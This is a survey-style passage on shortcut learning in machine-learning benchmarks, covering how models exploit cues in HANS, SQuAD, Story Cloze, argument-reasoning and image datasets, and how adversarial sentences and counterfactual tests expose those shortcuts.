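Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. The lexical overlap rule applies to 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs and gives the wrong label for 261 of them. A network that always followed the rule would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy.

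Only 128 of those 261 cases clearly count against the overlap rule. In the other 133, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care", so a network could learn to call such pairs contradictions and keep the rule for everything else. McCoy and colleagues suspect that exceptions are scarce in any inference dataset written by crowdworkers, since they are rare in MultiNLI even though it covers several genres. Presumably, few crowdworkers who are asked for a false sentence write one by rearranging the premise's words.

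### How HANS tests the three rules

The HANS challenge set contains the cases that MultiNLI lacks. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. One template places a phrase between a subject and its verb, which produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

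They also ruled out some other explanations for errors. Every noun in the vocabulary is a plausible subject or object of the verbs it appears with, so a network cannot reject a hypothesis merely because it is absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Some items depend on a verb that can take either a noun or a clause, as in "believed the lawyer" and "believed the lawyer saw the officer". For these, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction. Items that test a broad rule exclude any that also fall under a narrower one. HANS has just two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or contradictory.

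They trained four networks on MultiNLI. One ignores word order, one processes words in sequence, one uses a grammatical tree, and the fourth was BERT. All four were almost always right on the HANS items where the rules work. On the items where the rules fail, they mostly scored below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT, which had scored 84% on MultiNLI, did better on some templates than on others:

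| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" | "The actor saw the doctor" | 39% |
| "The judge called the lawyer" | "The lawyer called the judge" | 0% |
| "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" | "The doctor resigned" | 49% |
| "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" | "The lawyer danced" | 0% |

HANS is hard for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of it, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, and three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels, with 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments. If the networks had just found the sentences difficult, their errors should also have fallen on both labels. Instead, their errors fell mostly on one label, as one would expect if they were using the rules.

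McCoy and colleagues suggest that such rules may explain the networks' high scores on ordinary tests. But by their own count, the lexical overlap rule in its strict form applies to only about 0.6% of the MultiNLI training pairs, so it can't account for much of an 84% score. A looser version, in which a network becomes more likely to predict entailment as more words match, could account for more, but HANS does not measure that.

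### Training data or architecture

McCoy and colleagues attribute the failures on HANS mostly to the training data rather than to the design of the networks. They point to earlier work by Yoav Goldberg, in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects. That task requires telling a subject from an object, yet BERT scored 0% when HANS swapped the two. Training on MultiNLI probably did not erase this ability, because MultiNLI is much smaller than the text BERT had first trained on. More likely, nothing in MultiNLI trained BERT to apply the ability to inference.

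The network's design made some difference. The network with the grammatical tree beat the two simpler ones on the subsequence and constituent items, although all three were trained on the same data, MultiNLI. That dataset must therefore contain some evidence against the rules, and the tree helped that network use it.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained all four networks, with their designs unchanged, on MultiNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like pairs, an addition of about 8%. The new pairs used the same thirty templates as HANS but repeated none of its items. Accuracy on HANS became very high, except that the network without word order still failed where order was essential. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but the network without word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and the tree-based network from 67.0% to 63.9%.

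This might only mean that the networks had memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also left some templates out of training and tested on those. BERT learned to distinguish "certainly" from "probably" at the start of a sentence without having trained on those templates. But it scored 0% on passive sentences that were entailed, probably because the added pairs included many passives that were not. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another. On a separate dataset of comparisons between two things, the extra training helped a lot with short sentences and a little with long ones.

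Later results with RoBERTa suggest that a network's earlier training also matters. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was first trained on far more general text. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained both on MultiNLI, BERT scored about 52% on HANS and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. The inference data was the same, so whether it contains enough evidence against the rules seems to depend on what a network has already learned. McCoy and colleagues had already noted that BERT's advantage over the other three models might come from its earlier training.

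RoBERTa's overall score is close to the crowdworkers' 76%, but if it is nearly perfect on the half of HANS where the rules work, as the earlier networks were, it gets only about half of the other items right. Ravuru and Srivastava raised BERT to 65.0% and RoBERTa to about 78.6% by giving less weight to training examples that can be solved from the cues alone. These 2026 measurements are of networks from 2018 and 2019 and are a poor guide to today's large language models, which people usually prompt instead of training on MultiNLI.

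### Why networks settle on the easier rule

The intended rule fits MultiNLI at least as well as the overlap rule, so the loss alone cannot explain why networks learn the overlap rule. Part of the explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using data in which they controlled how simple each cue was.

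Shah and colleagues made images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. One class had a zero above a car and the other had a one above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these images and reached 100% accuracy. To test which half the networks used, the researchers replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photograph had essentially no effect on accuracy, while replacing the digit reduced it to chance. One of these networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so it could learn to tell cars from trucks but did not do so when it could use the digits.

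Ignoring the photographs didn't reduce accuracy in that experiment, because the digits were a perfect cue. In a second experiment, the simple cue was less accurate than the alternatives. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number could separate the two classes with a single cut-off, but noise limited it to 95% accuracy. Each of the others predicted the class perfectly, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the classes, so using it took six cut-offs. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the boundary between the classes needs. Networks trained on all 50 numbers relied only on the noisy one and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. When Shah and colleagues removed that number, the same networks learned to use the others and reached 100%.

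Accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the networks could have reached using the noisy number alone, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions. If networks trained on ordinary datasets do the same, adding a few counterexamples will not remove a shortcut, because a network can memorise each one and keep using the shortcut elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues also proved, for a small network and a simplified dataset, that the weights on the simple cue grow quickly while those on the complex cue stay near their starting values. It is less clear how far this applies to real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such demonstrations used partly artificial images because researchers lacked a general definition of a "feature".

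Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Their artificial examples hide two numbers, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c, in a list of 100 numbers x:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set how large the shortcut and core features appear in the input. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The core feature's predictivity was 0.9. Raising α_s relative to α_c makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

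The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier might rely partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to +1. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers, and purely linear networks had very little.

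In a simplified mathematical model of a network with one hidden layer, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. Here a is the feature's scale, and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which increases with predictivity. If one feature has a predictivity of 0.9 (μ = 1.28) and another 0.85 (μ = 1.04), the network should favor the less predictive feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The result shows which feature the network favors but is little help in estimating how strongly, because the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative.

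Availability is harder to measure outside artificial data. In photographs of birds, Hermann and colleagues found that networks used the background more than its predictivity warranted, and concluded that the background was more available than the bird. They then shrank the background, removed patches of it and took out its colour, and each change made the networks rely more on the bird. Without these tests, the argument would be circular, because it would infer availability from the same reliance that availability is meant to explain. Word overlap may similarly be more available to a language network than grammatical structure, because detecting it requires only the identity of the words, not their order. This would fit the HANS results, although HANS does not vary availability.

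A preference for simple rules can also lead a model to the intended rule. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small language models on sums with two operations, written out with an intermediate step. A model could get the final answer from the intermediate step, which takes one operation, or from the original sum, which takes two. Both methods are always right on error-free data, and models trained on such data learned to use the intermediate step, as intended.

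Wang and colleagues then corrupted some of the intermediate steps. The models kept using the steps at low error rates, even though skipping them would have given a slightly lower loss. They started skipping them only when the error rate passed a threshold. When the original sum had three operations, which made skipping harder, the models stayed with the intended method more. Simplicity bias leads to shortcuts when the unintended rule is the easier one.

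### What partial-input scores leave open

A partial-input baseline cannot settle whether a model uses a shortcut, because whether a model learns a cue depends on the network as well as the data. Feng and colleagues used rigged datasets to show that a dataset can have a low baseline score and still contain cues spread over both sentences. They found a similar effect in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% on hypotheses alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise, a gain equal to about 15% of the first classifier's errors.

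In one of those items, the added noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". The classifier now answered "contradiction", apparently because captions that end in "camera" often describe someone smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word seems useless to a person. That is fair for "camera" but less so for another of their examples, in which "train", from "toy train", was added to a hypothesis about a boy playing with toys. So some of the 4.5-point gain may come from real information about the premise.

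A partial-input model's high score doesn't show whether models given the full input also ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI. They selected items that a simple model could solve, usually from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a caption about a girl walking an ox in a green field. The new premise described the girl riding the ox in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis an entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

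They edited 50 items for each of the six possible changes of label and tested a RoBERTa model trained on full SNLI pairs:

| Original label | New label | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

The average is about 73%, so the model clearly did not ignore the premise, and the title's "but they don't" is right in that sense. But the model had scored 91% on the ordinary test, and Srikanth and Rudinger's statement that it was consistently above 70% does not hold for the 42% result. With only 50 items per row, the exact figures are uncertain. The results also do not rule out that cues in the hypothesis still influenced the model, since the added details and purposes typical of neutral hypotheses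 remained when the premise changed and may have biased it towards "neutral".

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test and applied it to ten datasets. For inference, they took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with one from another pair. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, compared with at least 97% on RTE, a smaller inference dataset.

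Only low partial-input scores reliably predicted these results. When a partial-input baseline beat the majority-class baseline by less than 10 points, models nearly always used the whole input. Results varied when the margin was larger. On three reading-comprehension datasets, the margin was 32 to 71 points, yet models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

The same test gave mixed results for GPT-3, which answered from a prompt without further training. With no worked examples in the prompt, it changed its answer on 92.9% of the altered MultiNLI pairs. With three examples of each label, that fell to 62.0%, although its ordinary accuracy rose. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the benchmark, which would help on the original pairs but not on the altered ones.

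For trained models, a simple remedy was to add mismatched pairs labelled neutral to the training data. When Elazar and colleagues did this with another language model, T5-large, the share of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But a model that passes this test may still rely on other shortcuts, such as word overlap. Two random sentences share few words, so a model using that shortcut would also pass, and could then fail HANS.

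The distinction between a cue that exists and one that a model uses still matters for newer systems. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies it to language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. The test moves a cue within the record of the agent's actions but leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from moving the cue.

### A cue learned for search but not for code

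Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted cues in the training data of an agent, a language model that can use tools while it works. The agent could search the web and run Python. It trained on 500 factual questions, which search helps to answer, and 500 mathematics problems, which Python helps to solve. Training used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the agent lost no reward if it ran a pointless search and ignored the result.

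In one training run, Yang and colleagues began every factual question with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. They then put the tag on mathematics problems, where searching does not help. On GSM8K, the agent averaged 40.1 searches per 100 problems with the tag and 0.9 without it. Before training, the tag had made almost no difference. But when they put code-like tags on the mathematics problems in training, the agent did not learn to run Python needlessly on factual questions with those tags.

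They also swapped the tags, putting code-like ones on the factual questions and search-like ones on the mathematics:

| Training questions with the tag | Kind of tag | Tool the tag might trigger | Extra needless calls when the tag is present (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | search-like | web search | +7.7 to +39.2 |
| Mathematics | code-like | Python | −0.3 to +5.2 |
| Factual | code-like | web search | 0.0 to +3.5 |
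| Mathematics | search-like | Python | −1.2 to +2.2 |

Agents trained without any tags showed differences of up to +5.3, so the +5.2 difference is not evidence of learning. Only search-like tags on factual questions had a clear effect.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to how well the agent had learned each task. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They argue that a cue can become attached to a tool only after the agent has learned to use that tool well, and that the effect is stronger when the cue's meaning suits the tool. The third row of the table supports the claim about meaning. The evidence for the claim about competence is weaker because it comes from comparing only two tools, which also differ in other ways. The study also used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and one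 training run per condition.

Yang and colleagues also varied how often one cue, an instruction about answer format, accompanied questions suited to search, and found that its effect appeared abruptly. When 80% of the training questions with the cue were suited to search, the cue increased needless searches on the harder mathematics problems by 11.7 points. At 70%, there was no increase. They leave open whether other cues or larger training runs have a similar threshold.

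Changing the reward removed the habit. A second language model judged each tool call, and the agent lost half a point of reward for each one judged unnecessary. After retraining, the search-like tags raised needless searches by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on the mathematics problems did not fall.

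## Reading comprehension tests passed without reading

A reading comprehension test gives a model a passage and scores its answer to a question about it. Some researchers built these tests with programs that turn news summaries into questions, and others paid people to write questions about a paragraph or endings for a story. Each method prevented some shortcuts and allowed others, so the cues sometimes differ from those in natural language inference, where most came from people writing sentences on request.

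### News summaries with a name removed

The CNN and Daily Mail websites publish a few bullet points with each article. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) used a program to remove a name from a bullet point and ask for the missing name. The program produced about a million questions on some 313,000 articles, far more than they could have written by hand.

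"Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend" anticipated one shortcut. A model could complete the Daily Mail question "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" with "cancer" without reading the article. The paper therefore replaced every name with an arbitrary marker such as "ent193" and reshuffled the markers each time a model received the article. It argued that a model could then answer only by using the article, so its performance "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

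One of their own examples can also be answered by finding the word "producer" in the extract they printed. The question is "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says," where X stands for the missing name. Only one name in the extract comes directly after "producer", and it is the right answer.

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, tested how many questions such matching could answer. They built a simple classifier that scores each name in the article on eight kinds of feature, such as how often it occurs and whether the words beside it match the words beside the gap. It got 67.9% of the CNN test questions right, more than the previous best single neural network (66.8%). Matching the neighbouring words mattered most. Without it, accuracy on the development questions fell from 67.1% to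 60.5%. A simplified version of the earlier team's neural network did better than the classifier, getting 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail.

They then went through 100 CNN questions by hand to find out what each one required.

| What the question requires | Questions | Classifier correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the words around the gap | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Finding one sentence that paraphrases the question | 41 | 32 | 39 |
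| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable, because the program mixed up names | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or too hard for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |

Only two of the 100 sampled questions required information from more than one sentence. The true share could plausibly be as high as about 7%, which is still small for a test of understanding whole articles. The neural network got 70 of the 75 answerable questions right, so it could hardly improve except by lucky guesses on the other 25. The markers made some of those 25 unanswerable. In one, the program had given a single group two different markers. Chen and colleagues also note that hiding the names takes away knowledge that human readers would use.

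These models did use the article, but for most questions they only had to find one sentence and match it to the bullet point.

### Questions written with the passage in view

For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers wrote up to five questions about a Wikipedia paragraph and highlighted each answer in the text. They were instructed to avoid the paragraph's wording, and the form disabled copying and pasting. The dataset has 107,785 questions on 536 articles. In a sample of 192 questions, 13.6% required combining information from multiple sentences.

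SQuAD's main score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the stored answer is "John Elway" and a model answers "Elway", all of the model's words are right, but it has given only half of the words in the stored answer. F1 combines those two shares, 1 and 0.5, into 0.67. By mid-2017 the best system averaged 84.7 out of 100, compared with 91.2 for people.

Because workers wrote each question while looking at its answer, the answer is always in the paragraph. Often only one phrase there is both the right type, such as a date or a person, and close to words from the question. A model can pick that phrase without working out what the sentence around it means. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this by adding a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembles the question but does not answer it. Their procedure,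 AddSent, has four steps. It might start from a question that asks which quarterback played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, where the answer is John Elway.

1. A program changes details of the question so that the new sentence cannot contradict the right answer. Here "38" became "37" and "Super Bowl XXXIII" became "Champ Bowl XXXIV".
2. It takes a fake answer of the same type from a fixed list. For a person, that is "Jeff Dean".
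3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

The finished sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF, a leading system of the time, answered "John Elway" before the sentence was added and "Jeff Dean" afterwards.

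AddSent tests all the surviving sentences on the model and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. Across sixteen published models, it reduced the average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. ReasoNet, which scored highest on the original questions, fell from 81.1 to 39.4. A milder version, AddOneSent, adds one of the sentences at random, without testing them on the model, and reduced the average to 46.6.

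The errors seem to come from word matching. In 96.6% of the failures of the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, the model took its answer from the added sentence. Models also did better on short questions. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, so the sentence it adds has few words in common with a short question. Of the questions BiDAF still got right, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it now got wrong.

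Training on such sentences helped mainly against sentences of the same kind. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on the original examples plus a copy of each with a distracting sentence added, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they used different fake answers and put the sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it had seen in training. BERT similarly replaced one shortcut with another after training on pairs like those in HANS.

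### Whether the added sentence is a fair test

Jia and Liang gave the same questions to crowdworkers, three per question, and took the majority answer. This human comparison is a check on two possible objections, that nobody writes paragraphs like this and that a sentence picked because it fools a model is bound to make the model look bad.

| | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (F1) | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |
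| Average of sixteen models (F1) | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |

The 13 points people lost on AddSent give the objection little support, because AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions of each item. With five groups of people answering, one is likely to make a mistake for ordinary reasons. Only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the added sentence. On AddOneSent, which removes this selection, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29. Selection also mattered when language models had to recall facts. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that the way an irrelevant sentence was chosen affected how much harm it did, but not which parts of the model were involved.

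The added sentences also almost never changed the right answer. Jia and Liang checked 100 of BiDAF's failures and found only one in which a reader could take the added sentence as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

The objection is partly right, because the models had trained on paragraphs without stray sentences like these, while the crowdworkers had been reading all their lives. The experiment therefore shows that a high SQuAD score is poor evidence that a model can tell an answer from a lookalike, but not how often the model would fail on ordinary paragraphs or what it could learn from other data.

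The objection applies with more force to AddAny, a version that appends ten words chosen by trial and error to fool a particular model, regardless of grammar. It cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. Jia and Liang could not test people on it. The gibberish that lowered one BiDAF model's F1 to 4.8 left the other three models between 46 and 61. These results are much better evidence about deliberate attacks than about reading.

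### Distractors in later models

The 2017 scores soon went out of date. Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, put later results next to them:

| Test (F1) | ReasoNet ensemble, 2017 | BERT-Base, 2018 | XLNet-Base, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

Bowman (2021) pointed out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers kept citing the 2017 experiment as if it described neural networks in general, even after error rates had roughly halved in two years. One of his examples is Linzen's 2020 article on linguistic generalization, which cited the experiment to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". The 2017 systems had learned entirely or almost entirely from SQuAD, whereas BERT and XLNet had first trained on large amounts of general text.

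Small networks can still fail badly. In *Power in Numbers* (2024), adding one distractor sentence halved ELECTRA-Small's score. Training with one distractor per paragraph again generalized poorly, but training with several made the network more robust.

Researchers now test large language models with longer and more plausible distractors. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. GPT-4's F1 score fell by 14 points when the researchers added four misleading paragraphs. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractors also mislead reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

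In May 2026, *The First Drop of Ink* reported on a test that hides one useful passage in a long input. The rest of the input ranges from the repeated filler sentence "The grass is green" to hard passages that are closely related to the question. Across models and datasets, accuracy did not fall in proportion to the share of hard passages.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents in the prompt lowered another model's factual accuracy by 30% to 40%. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. The test measures recall, since the documents never contain the answer.

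None of these tests repeats AddSent, so their results cannot be added to the table above. They show that distraction is still a weakness of language models in 2026, although it was earlier models that collapsed when a single sentence was added.

### Taking away the question or the passage

SQuAD looks much better under a different test. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained partial-input baselines on five datasets. The passage-only models received each passage with a randomly chosen question. The question-only models received the real question, with random text that still contained the possible answers in place of the passage.

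| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |

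SQuAD does best here because its shortcut, matching a question's words to a passage, needs both, so these baselines cannot reveal it.

The CNN result suggests that hiding the names worked. Always choosing the most frequent name in a CNN article gives the right answer 30.5% of the time, and the passage-only model scored only eight points higher. Who-did-What also asks for a name missing from a news story, but it leaves the names visible and offers about 3.5 options per question. A model that was not shown the question still got more than half of the answers right. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people.

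In the Children's Book Test, a model reads twenty sentences from a story, then chooses which of ten words fills a gap in the next sentence. When the missing word was a verb or preposition, models did slightly better without the story. This is unsurprising for prepositions, which often depend only on their own sentence. But the network used for these two word types was weak, and a better one might have gained something from the story. Kaushik and Lipton also say that the last of the twenty sentences is enough for comparable accuracy. Their figures support this for names (22.6% with the whole passage, 22.8% with the last sentence), but accuracy on common nouns fell from 31.6% to 24.8%.

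The same caution applies to bAbI, a set of twenty tasks whose short stories and questions are generated from templates. Models given only the passage scored above 50% on fourteen of the tasks. On one task, the model scored 60% with random questions and 39% with the right ones, which mainly shows that it had failed to learn the task.

Templates still leave such patterns in newer tests. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) studied CLadder, a program that writes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Many of its questions describe a web of causes, give probabilities and ask whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely. Comparing the first two probabilities is nearly always enough to answer these. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 87% across all question types using only surface features of the text.

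Five leading language models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points when Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the causes, which a formal solution requires. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned the patterns from copies of CLadder data on the web. But a model could also start comparing the two numbers in the question without having seen that data, so the deletion test doesn't show how the models learned to do this.

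### Endings written to be wrong

In the Story Cloze Test, a model gets the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues wrote in *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) that any model that did well on the test would show "some level of deeper story understanding".

The test was carefully designed. Crowdworkers wrote complete five-sentence stories. Other workers then saw the first four sentences and wrote a right ending and a wrong one. Each ending had to involve a character from the story and make sense on its own. The same person wrote both endings, so differences between writers could not reveal the answer. Nine simple methods all scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

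In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on the style of the endings, without the stories. It used an ending's length, its short runs of letters, and its word sequences, with most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their part of speech. It correctly labeled single endings as right or wrong 64.5% of the time. It scored 72.4% when choosing between the two endings of a pair, which is easier because it only has to pick the one that looks more like a right ending. The best system at the time scored only 2.3 points higher.

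People evidently write differently when they have to write a wrong ending to a story. Wrong endings more often began with a name and used words such as "hates", while right endings had more adjectives and used "and" more often. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, who tells him to grow up. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance." The wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected."

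The nine simple methods may have missed this because the official training data consisted of complete stories and contained no wrong endings. A model trained as the designers intended therefore had no examples from which to learn the style of wrong endings. Schwartz and colleagues instead trained on the development set, which has both right and wrong endings.

Later results show how much the story added. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019), a network without BERT scored 77.8% with the whole story and 75.9% with the endings alone. With BERT, the figures were 90.1% and 80.6%, so the stronger model got more out of both the style of the endings and the story. Much of the useful information in the story was probably in the last sentence before the ending. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl, 2018) reported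 higher accuracy with that sentence than with all four sentences of the story.

Better instructions might have prevented some of this. COPA, an older test of common sense, also had people write pairs of alternatives, but with instructions to be brief and to avoid names and slang. The style classifier scored 53.2% on it. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that COPA's smaller size, only 1,000 items, may account for part of the difference.

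### Arguments with the cue words balanced

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) designed *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* to test whether a model can follow an argument. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the usually unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. The reason supports the claim under one warrant and the opposite claim under the other. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that nobody has to use it. The correct warrant is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google". The alternative is that they all do, which would leave people no real choice.

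Habernal and his colleagues thought that a model could not solve the task "by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". In a competition the next year, only one entry scored above 60%.

BERT then reached 77%, while people without training averaged 79.8%. Niven and Kao (2019), who obtained this score in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, distrusted it because the data doesn't contain the knowledge about search engines and monopolies that such items require. The score also overstates how close BERT came to people, since it was the best of twenty training runs and the median run scored 71.2%.

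They looked for words that give away the correct warrant and measured each word's coverage and productivity. Coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in exactly one of the two warrants. Productivity is how often, in those items, the warrant with the word is correct. The strongest word was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. A rule that picks the warrant with "not" and guesses on the other items would therefore score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 57%.

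On the test items alone, where productivity was 52%, the same rule would score just under 52%. So "not" explains very little of BERT's result by itself, and BERT must have combined many weaker cues. When Niven and Kao trained it on the warrants alone, without claim or reason, its best run still scored 71%. They attribute the remaining six points to further cues, since supplying the reason added four points and supplying the claim added two. That sum is unreliable because it combines the best runs of separate experiments.

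Their second, much more convincing test paired every item with a copy in which the claim was negated and the answer reversed. If the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", for example, the correct warrant becomes "All other search engines redirect to Google". Each warrant is correct in one version and wrong in the other, so a model that ignores the claim scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

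Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes these models, but they were trained on only 1,210 items, so the result is weak evidence about what BERT could learn from better data.

Habernal and his co-workers had already found a similar result. When they doubled their training set in the same way, their models did no better than chance on the ordinary test. They suggested that the items had become too similar for simple models to tell apart, but the doubling more likely removed the cues those models depended on.

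## Texture, backgrounds and hospital markers in image recognition

Most cues in the text datasets arose because a person or a program wrote a sentence to fit a label. Photographs usually exist before anyone labels them, so their cues are mostly real regularities in what people photograph. Elephants have grey, wrinkled skin, and boats are usually on water. A network that uses such facts has learned something true, and better instructions to the labellers would not have prevented it. But if the network fails to recognise a boat in a dry dock, it lacks the intended capability.

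### A cat with an elephant's skin

A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain most objects, ranked the correct category among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 92.9% for a standard network of similar design. Results like this didn't fit researchers' common assumption that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

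Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set shape against texture in the same image. They had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed just because the drawings were unfamiliar. The cue-conflict experiment was meant to avoid this problem:

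1. The researchers collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The elephant textures were close-ups of skin, and the bottle textures showed many bottles side by side.
2. They kept only pictures that all four of the networks they planned to test classified correctly.
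3. They combined objects and textures by style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the colours and surface patterns of another while roughly keeping its outlines. Five images for each of the 256 pairings of categories made 1,280.
4. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked which object they saw and did not mention shape or texture.
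5. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers translated their answers from ImageNet's 1,000 categories into the 16.

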